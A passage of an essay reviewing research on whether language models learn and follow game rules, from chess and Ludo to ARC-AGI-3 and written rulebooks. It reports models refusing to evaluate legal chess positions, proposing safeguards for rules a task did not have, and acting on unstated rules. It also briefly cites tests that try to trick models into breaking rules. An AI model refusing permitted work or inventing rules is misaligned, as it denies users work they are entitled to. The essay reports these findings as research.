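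But the leaderboard gives the game record to chat models as well, so seeing it can't be enough. Another possibility is that training a model to hold conversations weakens its ability to continue a game record. This would explain the gap between the two GPT-3.5 models, but OpenAI hasn't published enough about how it trained them for outsiders to check.

The training data for gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct may also have contained an unusual amount of good chess. OpenAI's paper, which Willison quotes, describes GPT-4's training data as including games selected from strong players. Similar games could explain how gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct learned to play, but not why it plays legally more often than GPT-4.

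Liu and colleagues interpret Carlini's analysis as showing that the model relied on memorised patterns and not on genuine reasoning. But the model can't have relied mainly on memorised games, because games diverge too quickly. In a collection of about 61,000 grandmaster games, Frisoni and colleagues found that by each player's fifteenth move, only 3.5 per cent still matched another game move for move. A model that plays legally long after that point must have learned patterns that apply to new positions. Karvonen's small networks, which learned from game records alone, had a similar legal-move rate.

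Whatever the reason, the case shows that a general-purpose model without extended reasoning can play legally almost all the time. The later chat models' errors are therefore weaker evidence that such models can't learn the rules.

### Games lost through errors in the procedure

Some widely quoted failure rates include more than illegal moves. In *LLM Chess*, each model played 30 games against an opponent that played random moves, and could use three commands: show the board, list the legal moves, or make a move. A model lost if it took ten conversational turns without moving, or if it failed three times on the same turn to give a valid command or legal move. The researchers called both failures instruction-following errors.

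| Average share of games | Without extended reasoning (29 models) | With extended reasoning (15 models) |
|---|---|---|
| Lost through an instruction-following error | 71.9% | 24.4% |
| Drawn | 24.6% | 30.2% |
| Lost by checkmate | 2.8% | 0.0% |
| Won by checkmate | 0.7% | 45.4% |

The averages exclude more than ten models that scored zero, often because of the same errors, so the full set of models did worse than the table suggests.

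The 71.9 per cent figure counts lost games, not illegal moves, and a reply in the wrong format could lose a game just as an illegal move could. The models could list the legal moves, so they could avoid these errors without knowing the rules.

The format can affect the results. According to the project's web page, *Can a Large Language Model play chess?*, the program running the games at first accepted only replies that exactly matched the name of a command. This worked well with OpenAI's models but not with others, so the developer changed the program to search for a command anywhere in the reply.

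The commands also caused some of the difficulty. When the researchers put the board and the legal moves in the prompt and left only the command to move, o4-mini's score rose from 73.3 to 96.7 per cent and Grok 3 Mini's from 61.7 to 71.7 per cent, counting a draw as half a win. Both models used their low reasoning settings.

A model could avoid these errors and still play chess badly. GPT-4o lost no games through them, but it won only one of its 30 games against the random opponent and drew 27. Of the models with extended reasoning, o3 at its medium setting won all 30, while DeepSeek-R1 lost 60 per cent of its games through instruction-following errors.

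Tests also differ in how many mistakes they allow. A model that usually makes a legal move only on its third attempt would often stay in the game in *LLM Chess* but lose quickly on the leaderboard. According to Frisoni and colleagues, the chess contest in Kaggle's Game Arena, where commercial models play each other, gives no list of legal moves and allows three retries before a model loses. The share of games lost through illegal moves therefore can't be compared across these tests, but the share of first attempts that are legal is easier to compare.

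*ChessArena* found similar problems in complete games. Liu and colleagues ran more than 800 games with 13 models and gave most of the models a list of legal moves, because those models could not play effectively without one. A few still did worse than a player that moved at random, mainly because they failed to write a legal move in the required form. No model beat Maia-1100, a program trained to play like a human amateur. Newer models do better, with 20 combinations of model and reasoning setting rated above Maia-1100 on the November leaderboard, all without a list of legal moves.

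### Ludo and the rule about overshooting

Language models also break the rules of much simpler games. In Ludo, each player rolls a die to race four pieces around a track. A piece usually needs a six to leave its base and an exact roll to finish. *LudoBench* (Jain and Kumar, 2026) tested six models on 480 positions, giving them the board, the roll and the rules in words, but no list of legal moves. The models only had to choose which piece to move.

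The table covers 11 types of position, with 40 examples of each. In the overshoot positions, the roll would take one piece past the finish, so the rules don't allow that piece to move. The last column is the average for the three types in which the player had rolled a six.

| Model | Illegal moves, all types | Overshoot positions | After a six |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Chat | under 1% | 0% | 0% |
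| Claude 3.5 Haiku | under 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen-Plus | 4% | 43% | 0% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 8% | 8% | 4% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 10% | 5% | 4% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 39% | 55% | 0% |

Qwen-Plus made about 18 illegal moves in these 440 positions, an overall rate of 4 per cent. All but one were in the overshoot positions, and it moved illegally in nearly half of those. Random errors would be spread much more evenly.

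It is less clear whether Qwen-Plus misunderstood the rule. It could have made an arithmetic error, since applying the rule requires adding the roll to the piece's position and comparing the sum with the finishing square. Researchers could test this by asking the model where the piece would land before asking for its move.

The perfect results after a six are also hard to interpret. A six lets pieces leave the base, so a much larger share of the possible answers is legal. A model that picked a piece almost at random might seldom break the rules in these positions. Jain and Kumar suggest instead that Qwen-2.5-7B did well because these decisions were simpler.

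How well the models followed the rules had little to do with how well they played. Jain and Kumar compared the models' choices with those of a program that searches ahead. All six models agreed with the program only 40 to 46 per cent of the time, including the two that almost never made an illegal move. When a player could either capture a piece or bring one home, DeepSeek-Chat always captured, while the search program preferred to bring one home.

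### Chess positions that break the rules

*Beyond Accuracy* tested whether models recognise impossible chess positions. It gave six models 500 illegal positions, with faults such as two white kings, no black king, or a white pawn on the first rank. It prompted the models to check each position and to refuse to evaluate any that were illegal.

| Model | Illegal positions rejected |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96.0% |
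| GPT-5.1 | 90.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 79.2% |
| Kimi K2 Turbo | 74.0% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 55.6% |
| DeepSeek Chat | 44.2% |

Of the six models, only Gemini 2.5 Flash used extended reasoning, which may have helped it. Kimi's result includes 41 positions for which it gave no answer because of technical limits. It rejected 80.6 per cent of the positions it did answer.

A model can reject many illegal positions without knowing the rules if it also rejects legal ones, as the models in the same study often did. The researchers made 500 legal positions without pawns and rotated each board 180 degrees, which leaves the value of the position essentially unchanged. The six models together refused to evaluate a position 355 times before the rotation. After it, they refused 1,367 times, in nearly half of the 3,000 cases, and usually declared the position illegal.

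The stated reason for 818 of these refusals was that a player had more than one king, although every position had exactly one king of each colour. The models seem to have misread the boards. In most of the rotated positions, the white king stood on one of the two ranks where Black's pieces start, so the FEN string looked very different from that of an ordinary game.

Grok 4.1 Fast is the clearest example of why both kinds of error matter. It accepted almost half of the illegal positions, but in 387 of the 500 pairs of legal positions it refused to evaluate the original, the rotated one, or both.

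The test also measures different knowledge than a count of illegal moves does, because a model can spot a second king by counting kings, without knowing how any piece moves.

### Rewarding legal moves

Developers can also use reinforcement learning to teach a model which moves are illegal. A program scores the model's own answers, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

Frisoni and colleagues tried this on ten small networks trained only on chess. Each started from a network of about 50 million parameters trained on Lichess games and then learned to imitate one grandmaster. For the reinforcement learning, the network proposed eight moves in each position, and a program scored them as follows:

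- A legal move scored 1.
- Text that was not a properly written move scored −1.
- A properly written but illegal move scored 0.5 − *d*, where *d* measures how much its spelling differs from that of the nearest legal move, on a scale from 0 to 1.

For example, if the nearest legal move is "Ne6", then "Nf6" differs in one of three characters and scores about 0.17. The partial score gives the network some guidance even when all its proposed moves are illegal. But it rewards similar spelling, which has little to do with how the pieces move.

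The training raised the legal-move rate for nine of the ten networks but did not make them stronger players. Against Stockfish's weakest level, all ten drew more often, by an average of 4.3 percentage points, and eight won less often. Frisoni and colleagues attribute the extra draws to more cautious play.

A filter that allows only legal moves raised the average score of the five best networks from 64.1 to 77.1 per cent, counting a draw as half a win. With reinforcement learning alone, the score was 63.6. Illegal moves had clearly lost these networks many points, so the training either failed to prevent most of them or made the networks' other moves worse. With both, the score was 77.5, barely higher than with the filter alone.

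For a general-purpose model, the gain in legal moves can be much larger. Liu and colleagues trained the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3-8B in three stages. It learned first from conversations about chess, then from selected answers by models playing in *ChessArena*, and finally through reinforcement learning that rewarded the correct format, legal moves and good moves. After each stage, they again tested how well it chose a move from the board alone and listed every legal move of a given piece.

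| Stage of training | Chosen moves that were legal | Listed moves that were legal | Share of all legal moves listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 9.8% | 14.1% | 18.8% |
| After conversations about chess | 15.1% | 20.6% | 29.5% |
| After answers from games | 66.3% | 51.9% | 45.3% |
| After reinforcement learning | 87.6% | 52.6% | 50.1% |

Reinforcement learning cut the share of illegal moves the model chose from about a third to an eighth. But when the model had to list a piece's moves, almost half of those it named were still illegal, nearly the same share as before. Choosing a move requires identifying only one legal move, whereas listing a piece's moves requires applying the rules to that piece in full. The model seems to have learned mainly to pick safer moves, and little more about how the pieces move.

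## How much experience people and models need to learn a game

Karvonen's larger chess network trained on 16 million games and still made about two illegal moves in every thousand. People often pick up an unfamiliar video game in a few minutes. This contrast is the basis of a common argument about how models learn:

1. People learn the rules of a new game in minutes.
2. Models need millions of games to learn the rules of one.
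3. So people and models learn in different ways.
4. The models' way is less general, because a learner that grasped the rules would not need so many examples.

The argument is about sample efficiency, which is how little experience a learner needs. Two learners can be compared fairly only at the same level of performance. Toshniwal and colleagues' chess network already gave a legal square in 74 per cent of tests after 15,000 games, so much of the experience in premise 2 served to remove the remaining errors. People who say they learned a game in minutes usually mean that they knew what to do, not that they would break the rules only twice in a thousand moves.

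A fair comparison also has to count the same kinds of experience for people and models. *Assessing Adaptive World Models in Machines with Novel Games* (Ying, Collins and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes a learner's model of one environment, such as a mental map of New York, from abstract knowledge that applies in many environments, such as how objects move. The more useful the abstract knowledge, the less a learner has to observe in a new environment. Premise 1 includes only the player's minutes in the new game and leaves out all their earlier experience, while Premise 2 includes all of the model's experience, because a network trained only on chess starts from random numbers.

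### Learning video games by inferring their rules

The evidence for premise 1 comes mostly from video games. *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds* (Liu, Warrier and colleagues, 2026) claims that people learn new video games within minutes, citing *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (Brenden Lake and colleagues, 2017). *How Many Exposures Does a World Model Need?* (Onoda, Kawano and colleagues, 2026) puts the figure at minutes or a few hundred actions.

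In 2021, Pedro Tsividis and colleagues built a program that learns such games by inferring their rules. According to *Reason to Play* (Botos, Kumar and colleagues, 2026), the program considers possible rules about what happens when objects meet, updates its estimate of which rules are true as it plays, and plans by simulating the game under those rules.

*Language and Experience* (Colas, Mills and colleagues, 2025) compared people with several programs on ten games of this kind. The players saw only a grid of coloured squares and had to find out which colours were deadly, which they could push, and what counted as winning. Each game had four levels, and each person played five of the games with 15 lives per game. In nine of the ten games, the median player finished all the levels within ten lives.

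The exception was a game that required quick planning to protect allies, in which the median player didn't finish any levels. In a game about combining objects, a quarter of the players tested the combinations systematically and did about as well as the best program, while 40 per cent finished fewer than two levels.

A neural network that started from nothing and learned by trial and error finished no level of any game within ten lives. Llama 3.1, a general-purpose language model from 2024, never finished more than one level of a game. But a program that extended Tsividis and colleagues' approach solved all ten games. When it learns from play alone, it judges each possible set of rules by a standard formula of probability theory:

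*P(T | E) ∝ P(E | T) × P(T)*

Here *T* is a complete set of rules and *E* is everything that has happened so far. *P(T)* is how plausible the rules were before play began, and it is higher for sets with fewer rules. *P(E | T)* is how probable the events would be if those rules were true. For example, if the player touches a yellow square and dies, every set of rules in which yellow is harmless becomes less probable.

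A game with only five kinds of object allows more than 10^20 sets of rules, so the program can't check them all. It keeps 20 sets at a time and tries changing one rule in each. It can learn from a few lives because Colas and colleagues gave it the language the games were written in and a preference for simple rules. The program therefore starts with objects and collisions built in, while a chess network that starts with only move lists has to learn even that there is a board.

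### Being told the rules and working them out

Premise 1 is also misleading about chess because people usually learn it from words. To find out how much difference words make, Colas and colleagues gave some players advice that an earlier player had written after finishing the game. With this advice, the median number of attempts players needed fell from 4 to 2.25. The advice helped most in games with several dangers or rules that were hard to guess, and least in games that depended on fast reactions.

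The messages did not cover all the rules. About two-thirds included information about how to win, and 11 per cent contained an error. One message wrongly warned a player that green blocks were dangerous, and the player avoided them for three lives, while others touched them about five times in the same period. Full and accurate instructions might have helped more. When the researchers gave a planning program the true rules, it solved most of the games in its first life.

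In these games, advice cut the number of attempts by a little less than half, which is tiny compared with the difference between minutes and millions of games. The effect would probably be larger in chess, because a sentence or two can explain a rare move, such as an *en passant* capture, that someone learning only by watching might wait a long time to see.

### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 is a test that compares people and models on games whose rules they have to work out for themselves. It has 135 games, of which 25 are public and the rest private (ARC Prize Foundation, *ARC-AGI-3*, 2026). The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours and can press a few keys, click on a cell, or both. Nobody explains what the controls do or how to win. A model is told only that it is playing a game, that its goal is to win, and how to reply.

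Each game has at least six levels. The first is easy, and later levels introduce new rules or combine those from earlier ones. The designers tried to make games that are unlike existing ones and require only basic knowledge that people share, for example that objects persist, that things fall and bounce, and that some objects pursue goals. They avoided letters, numbers and conventions such as green for "go".

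The test doesn't count illegal moves. A player who misunderstands a rule wastes actions instead, so the score depends on how many actions each level takes:

*level score = (h / a)²*

Here *a* is the number of actions the model used, and *h* is roughly the median number used by people who completed that level. If *h* is 20 and the model used 40 actions, it scores 25 per cent. A model can earn a small bonus for using fewer than *h* actions, which can make up for a slower level in the same game. Later levels count for more, and a level the model doesn't finish scores zero.

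These choices make weak models' scores very low. A model that completed only the first level of a six-level game, as efficiently as a person, would score about 5 per cent for that game.

### How people did

ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports a study of 458 members of the public, who came to a testing centre in San Francisco and tried each game only once. Successful attempts took a median of 8.1 minutes, which supports the "minutes" in premise 1. But people finished the game in only 145 of the 342 attempts on the public games (42 per cent).

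| Game | People who tried it | People who finished it |
|---|---|---|
| r11l | 10 | 10 |
| tu93 | 13 | 9 |
| tr87 | 12 | 6 |
| ka59 | 10 | 3 |
| lp85 | 54 | 15 |
| bp35 | 14 | 2 |

In 15 of the 25 public games, more than half of the people who tried the game didn't finish it. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average tester would have scored 48 per cent on these games.

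The foundation says people can solve 100 per cent of the games, by which it means that at least two people finished each one. This figure is partly a result of selection, because the foundation tested 414 candidate games and left out or revised any that didn't meet this standard.

People who don't finish a game may still have learned its rules. Only 2 of 14 people finished bp35, but at least ten completed six or more of its nine levels. Some people may have given up early, since the median failed attempt lasted 5.9 minutes and the testers had at least 20 minutes. In ka59, though, three of the ten people didn't complete even the first level. Premise 1 is true of many people and many games, but not of everyone.

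### From under 1 per cent to 100 per cent

When the foundation released the full test in March 2026, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5 per cent on the private games used to test commercial models. Eight months later, TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra was the first model to reach 100 per cent.

| Model | Result reported | Standard setup | Setup that keeps the model's reasoning |
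|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March 2026 | 0.5% | no result |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 7.8% | 38.3% (public games) |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | 70.3% | 100% |

The 70.3 per cent figure comes from ARC Prize, as quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026). Faisal (2026) also stresses in *ARC Prize 2026* that the model reached 100 per cent only with a special setup.

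The two setups differ in what the model can remember. When OpenAI tested GPT-5.6 Sol, it found that the standard setup discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. The model could see its past moves and brief notes, but not the thinking behind them, so it had to interpret the game again each turn. Once the history grew too long, the setup also deleted the oldest part. On the public games, keeping the reasoning and summarising the history instead of deleting it raised the score from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent.

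ARC Prize defends the standard setup as a way to compare all models under the same conditions, and expects a truly general system to decide for itself what to write down. But a person playing the game can remember why they made their last move, so the setup that keeps the model's reasoning is closer to how people are tested. A low score in the standard setup may reflect poor note-taking more than slow learning.

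ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compares how many actions the model and the human testers used. With its reasoning kept and its effort set to maximum, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96 per cent of levels, and 51.7 per cent fewer per level on average. The median for each level includes only people who completed it.

The count also leaves out the thinking between actions, so although GPT-6 Astra needed less experience of each game than most people did, it didn't necessarily need less effort. A model can reason at length before it presses a key, while the testers had limited time and earned a bonus for finishing games, not for using few actions. GPT-6 Astra's 99.9 per cent score cost nearly $19,000, or about $340 a game if spread over the 55 games in that set. A human tester's fees were about $13 a game.

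### The rules that GPT-6 Astra wrote down

GPT-6 Astra kept notes in a shorthand that it made up as it played. In one game, the player clicks controls that lengthen, shorten or rotate coloured parts. The model wrote "9−=(39,4), rotate=(49,18)" to record which cell to click for each operation. Once it had learned what the controls did, it wrote plans such as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", where 8 and 10 are colours. In another game, it noted its position, the direction it faced and whether it was carrying anything.

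The first of these notes gives rules for what each click does. The others record the state of the game and a plan, which are little use without such rules. In a different setup that let it run code, GPT-6 Astra wrote a small program for a maze game with guards. It started with route-finding, then added rules for combat and the guards' patrols, and wrote another program to check its predictions against what happened on the screen.

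Earlier models often had part of a rule but couldn't build on it. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-5.5 mistook one game for *Breakout*, in which a player bounces a ball off a bat to knock out bricks. In another game, ka59, Claude Opus 4.7 completed the first level in 37 actions on the false assumption that clicking teleported its character. That assumption was good enough for the first level, but the second required pushing and matching shapes, and the model never recovered. A single success is therefore weak evidence that a player has learned the rules, much as a legal opening move is weak evidence that a model has learned the rules of chess.

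In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), Marcus called it "*extraordinarily* vindicating" that an OpenAI product now explicitly builds symbolic models of the world, which he has long said AI needs. He said the key question is how robust this ability is, and that nobody knows the answer. This doubt is much narrower than his earlier claim about mimicry.

### Whether earlier training preserves the argument

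GPT-6 Astra's results are a counterexample to premise 2 if the premise is about all models. The model learned unfamiliar games with less experience in them than most successful players needed. But it did so by reasoning about what it saw and keeping notes, rather than by training to predict the next move in many game records. Premise 2 still holds for networks like Karvonen's, which are trained from scratch on chess records alone.

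A defender of the argument can reply that GPT-6 Astra had already trained on far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime. If that text counts as experience, the model is still less sample-efficient than a person. This may well be true, but it doesn't show that the model's way of learning is less general. A learner that needed a lot of preparation may still handle a new game well, just as someone who took 30 years to become a good detective may solve an unfamiliar case quickly.

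The reply is more serious if the training included many games like those in the test, because a model could then recognise a familiar kind of puzzle instead of working out a new one. The ARC Prize Foundation believes that something like this happened with its two earlier tests. In its paper, it explains how a developer could have a model invent millions of similar puzzles, solve them and train on the solutions. The foundation deliberately made the private games in ARC-AGI-3 unlike the public ones. This protects against memorised answers, but less well against practice on a huge variety of invented games. We can't tell from OpenAI's scores alone whether GPT-6 Astra had such practice.

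Some systems in the foundation's public competition were built for the test. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes one that scored 75.56 per cent on the public leaderboard, using an openly available language model without internet access. The system wasn't trained on the test games. It tried short sequences of actions and saved both the rules it confirmed and the guesses it rejected in files for later use. But Frieder built it for this competition, so its score reflects human work on this type of game as well as the model's ability to learn.

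### What people bring to a new game

If a model's training counts as experience, a person's earlier experience should count too. Someone who is awake for 16 hours a day has had about 117,000 hours of it by age 20. Ying and colleagues describe research on how children, starting in infancy, choose actions that work as experiments on how the world behaves. Evolution has also shaped the brains and senses that people start with. This background helps people play the ARC-AGI-3 games, because the games are built around objects, movement and goals.

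Evolution and childhood therefore weaken the contrast between premises 1 and 2 but don't remove it. Evolution didn't give anyone the rules of a particular video game, while a language model may have read guides to many games and their code. People might also inherit a better way of learning rather than a store of facts. Researchers have no agreed way to convert years of childhood, or millions of years of evolution, into an amount of text, so nobody can say how much more efficient people are overall.

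Experiments can show how much earlier experience helps in a new game. Onoda and colleagues trained a small network of 35 million parameters on recordings of people playing some of the public ARC-AGI-3 games. They then showed it recordings of games it had never seen. At each step, the network predicted the next picture, then adjusted to what actually happened.

Most of the picture stays the same from one step to the next, so a program that copied the last picture would get 98.8 per cent of the cells right. Onoda and colleagues therefore scored only the cells that a particular rule changed. They tracked 69 rules, such as one that rotates a piece, across 20 games and counted how often each rule had come up before. They treated a rule as learned once the network's average accuracy on it reached 70 per cent and stayed there.

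The network learned one rule in five within ten occurrences, half of them within 36 and 62 per cent within 100. The researchers also tested versions without the earlier training or without learning in the new game:

| Version of the network | Average accuracy over the first 100 or so occurrences | Rules never learned |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier training and learning in the new game | 73.8% | 31.4% |
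| Learning in the new game only | 36.8% | 75.8% |
| Earlier training only | 18.4% | 95.7% |

Practice on other games roughly doubled the network's accuracy after the same amount of experience with a new game. Without that experience, the practice was almost useless, so it had made the network better at learning rather than simply teaching it rules that the games shared. Marosi and Antal found a similar benefit within chess. Models that had learned the rest of the game needed only a small fraction of the usual training to learn the withheld lessons about check.

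The network's knowledge of a rule was still uneven. After seeing a piece move up, it could sometimes predict the first move to the left. But it was generally worse at predicting moves in new directions and clicks on new objects than familiar changes in new places. A person who understood what a key or a click did would probably make fewer such errors, though the researchers didn't test people on this task.

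### Whether people and models learn in the same way

Even if people and models need similar amounts of experience inside a game, they might use it differently. Botos and colleagues compared eight language models with 32 people who learned simple video games in a brain scanner. The models were versions of Qwen 3.5 and DeepSeek that use extended reasoning. They received the positions of the coloured objects as text and some general hints about such games, but not the rules.

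The language models needed about as many steps as people to win a level for the first time. The researchers measured how much each system's distribution of step counts differed from the human distribution, with zero meaning no difference. The language models scored between 0.28 and 0.65, and Tsividis and colleagues' rule-inferring program scored 0.49. Two networks that learned each game by trial and error scored more than 3, because they needed orders of magnitude more steps.

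The language models and both trial-and-error systems are all neural networks, so the large difference between them isn't a difference between brains and neural networks in general. Botos and colleagues attribute most of it to what each system started with. The language models started with broad knowledge, which the researchers couldn't measure or remove. Some of the games were also versions of well-known ones, such as *Zelda* and *Lemmings*, though the players saw only coloured squares.

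The count of steps to a first win leaves out levels that a player never won. People solved 75 per cent of levels, while the language models solved between 11 and 65 per cent. To win the same level again, people needed a median of 32 steps, compared with 45 to 88 for the models. Some models repeated their whole first route, including detours that they had already identified as unnecessary. The larger Qwen models did this less often, and the DeepSeek models almost never did.

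The researchers then used the models' internal activity to predict people's brain activity as they played. The predictions were weak but about ten times better than those based on the trial-and-error networks. In the visual areas, the correlation was 0.07 to 0.10 for the best language models and below 0.015 for the trial-and-error networks.

This is only weak evidence that people and models learn rules in the same way. Removing 90 per cent of the game's history hardly changed the predictions, and neither did the hints about how such games work. So the similarity seems to be in how people and models represent the current scene, rather than in how they infer rules from earlier events.

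To study how people and models learn games, Liu and colleagues asked 64 people to think aloud while playing the public ARC-AGI-3 games. They then compared 144 successful games by people with 119 by language models with added tools for memory and planning. People compared the game with something familiar in 25.7 per cent of their successful games, and models did so in 21.8 per cent of theirs. One person, for example, guessed that an object was a teleport pipe, as in the *Mario* games, and dropped the idea when it didn't work.

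Both people and models usually corrected their wrong beliefs about the rules. People corrected 11 of 15, and models corrected 451 of 593. Models anticipated 7 to 11 per cent of the rules before seeing them in action, compared with 4 per cent for people.

People described rules loosely more often than models did. In half of the games people played, they gave at least one loose description, such as saying that an enemy "follows" the player without giving details of its timing. The figure for models was 14.3 per cent, and one model recorded a guard's route as five exact coordinates. People also explored without a particular hypothesis more often than models did. Some of the difference may come from the method. People speaking aloud leave out much of what they know, while models write long records and receive the picture as numbers.

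These results don't support a sharp division between people who infer rules and models that only store examples, at least for the best recent models. But familiar analogies helped both groups, so the results can't show how well either would learn without them. Liu and colleagues recommend testing with new games whose rules contradict familiar expectations. If models needed far more actions than people to learn such games, that would be much better evidence for the argument's conclusion than the number of games an untrained network needs to learn chess.

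## Rules given in words instead of examples

A model that gets the rules in words doesn't have to infer them, but it may still break them. ChatGPT could explain that a queen can't jump over a knight, yet it made that move in a game. Companies also use written instructions to control their models' behavior, so it matters whether results about game rules apply to those instructions.

### Stating a rule and then breaking it

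*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often models fail to apply concepts they can define, using tasks other than games. The researchers asked models to define a concept and then to use it, for example by classifying cases. The models gave correct definitions 94.2 per cent of the time, but all of them often failed to use concepts they had defined correctly.

*Scaffolding the Strategist* (2026) reports a more extreme case, though with strategies rather than rules. In a simulated market, GPT-4.1-mini described the right strategy in 19 to 33 per cent of cases, depending on the prompt, but acted on it in only one of 135 cases. GPT-5-mini, which reasons before it answers, acted correctly in 7 to 26 per cent.

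There are several possible explanations for such gaps, and they predict different results:

| Possible explanation | What should happen if it is right |
|---|---|
| The model has learned the words of the rule but not how to use them | It fails even on a single simple case |
| It doesn't notice that the rule applies | It succeeds when someone reminds it of the rule |
| It makes a mistake in carrying out the rule | It does better with more reasoning or a calculator |
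| A familiar pattern overrides the rule | Its errors follow the familiar pattern |
| Breaking the rule helps it complete a task or satisfy a user | It breaks the rule more often when it has more to gain |

*Beyond Instruction Following* (2024) uses "triggering error" for a failure to notice that a rule applies and "execution error" for a mistake in carrying it out.

### From simple rules to long rulebooks

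*Can LLMs Follow Simple Rules?* (Mu, Chen and colleagues, 2023) presents 14 short scenarios with 19 rules in total. Nine rules prohibited an action, such as revealing a secret key, and ten required one. A program checked the answers in 1,695 test cases, some of which included attempts to trick the model, such as by claiming that the rule had changed. GPT-4 came close to a perfect score, but most other models broke rules in a significant share of cases. It made little difference whether the rules were in the user's message or the system prompt, which contains a developer's instructions to the model.

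*RuleArena* (Zhou, Hua and colleagues, 2024) gave models 816 problems along with the relevant rules. It used 95 real rules: 10 on airline fees, 31 on US income tax and 54 on player transactions in the NBA, the American basketball league. GPT-4o solved 2 per cent of the easiest airline problems and none of the harder ones. An early model with extended reasoning, o1-preview, solved 54 per cent at the easiest level and 21 per cent at the hardest.

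Zhou and colleagues also measured how often models left out a rule and how often they misapplied one. On the easiest airline problems, GPT-4o used only 62 per cent of the relevant rules, but it applied 86 per cent of those correctly. When it was given one worked example, it used 89 per cent of the relevant rules and solved 32 per cent of the problems. Much of its difficulty therefore seems to have been noticing which rules applied.

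The models most often left out rules that apply only in certain cases. For example, a passenger whose bag is both too heavy and too large pays only the higher of the two fees, but one model instead added a $200 overweight fee and a $30 oversize fee. Models also confused similar NBA rules and made more errors with rules that combined several earlier results.

These are old models, but newer tests still find that models struggle to follow long lists of rules. *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) tested five models on writing short essays while following 10 to 160 rules, most of which required or banned particular words. With 80 rules, no model wrote an essay that followed them all. A model can follow most of the rules and still fail this test, because small failure rates add up over 80 rules as they do over the moves of a chess game. *Deconstructing Instruction-Following* (2026) reports that nearly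 all models complied less well once a prompt contained more than 15 constraints.

Exceptions can be difficult for models even in short sets of rules. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) describes 20 deliberately difficult scenarios with layered exceptions. Three of the four model configurations tested failed a case with an exception to an exception.

### Games with unfamiliar rules

A model asked to apply the rules of chess may be relying on the many games it has seen instead of the rules. Świechowski, Żychowski and Mańdziuk (2026), in *Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models. Lessons Learned from General Game Playing*, reduced this problem by giving four models the rules of 35 games in a formal notation. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best of the four, predicted the exact position after one move in 95.6 per cent of cases and listed all the legal moves, with no illegal ones, in 83.9 per cent.

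In chess, it produced a perfect list only 15 per cent of the time, although chess was probably one of the most familiar games in the set. This is a strict measure, because one missing move makes the whole list wrong. On average, its list and the correct one shared 78 per cent of the moves that appeared in either.

Świechowski and colleagues then replaced the meaningful names in the rules, such as "capture", without changing how the games worked. They gave the models a series of five moves and checked whether they reached exactly the right position.

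| Names in the rules | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-OSS 120B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original names | 73.4% | 59.1% | 38.9% |
| Random strings of characters | 64.3% | 41.1% | 7.9% |
| "term1", "term2" and so on | 58.3% | 42.7% | 8.3% |
| Unrelated words, such as "chair" | 52.3% | 31.3% | 1.4% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro still applied most of the rules without familiar names, so the researchers' description of the decline as mild is fair for that model, but GPT-OSS lost most of its accuracy. All three models did worst with unrelated words, which suggests that the usual meanings of those words made the rules harder to apply.

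Models also added rules that they weren't given. The description of a trading game called *farmers* left out two rules that people would expect. These rules would let a player who buys or grows one kind of goods keep any other kinds they hold. Without them, the player loses those other goods. Gemini 2.5 Pro pointed out the omission when the researchers asked whether the description contained mistakes, but it still acted as if the missing rules were there when it had to work out the next position.

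*Phantom Guardrails* (2026) reports a similar error by a model that reviewed records of a task resembling a board game. In 15 of 60 trials, the model proposed a safeguard against repeating a position or moving to an occupied square, though the task had no such rule. When the researchers added a sentence saying that there were no unstated rules, it made no such proposals in 60 trials. This suggests that the model had assumed a familiar rule applied because nothing excluded it, and that an explicit statement could prevent the error.

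Some errors were of a different kind. In a game called *battlebrushes*, which allows moves in only four directions, the Gemini models sometimes moved diagonally. Both had listed the legal moves perfectly when given a single position, so they probably failed to apply the rule when they also had to choose several moves and update the position.

Information that contradicts what a model has learned seems harder for it to use than information that is merely new. *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning* (2025) found that models answered 60 to 75 per cent of questions correctly when the premises added new information, but only about 50 per cent, no better than guessing, when the premises contradicted what the models had learned.

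The problem can be severe when a model has to infer the altered rules from examples. *SciGame* (2026) changed familiar scientific laws and asked models to discover the new ones from observations. On altered laws about change over time, GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 9.7 per cent of attempts with four fixed observations and 16.7 per cent with an adaptive procedure. The same model did very well on ARC-AGI-3, where the games' rules are new but do not deliberately contradict known science.

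### Turning a rulebook into a program

Another approach is to have the model translate the rules into code once, so that it doesn't have to apply them on every move. Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues (2025), in *Code World Models for General Game Playing*, did this with Gemini 2.5 Pro:

1. The researchers gave the model the rules in words and records of five games of random moves.
2. The model wrote a Python program to list the legal moves, update the position and decide when the game was over.
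3. Automatic tests compared the program's output with the recorded games. The model received the errors and revised the program.
4. During play, a conventional search method used the program to explore possible moves and choose one.

The researchers tested ten games, including four they had invented. For comparison, Gemini 2.5 Pro also played directly, using extended reasoning and the same rules and records. Nobody told it which moves were legal, and it forfeited if it failed to give a valid move in time. The table shows its results from 200 games of each type against the player that used the program.

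| Game | Invented for the study | Games Gemini forfeited when playing directly | Accuracy of the program in tests |
|---|---|---|---|
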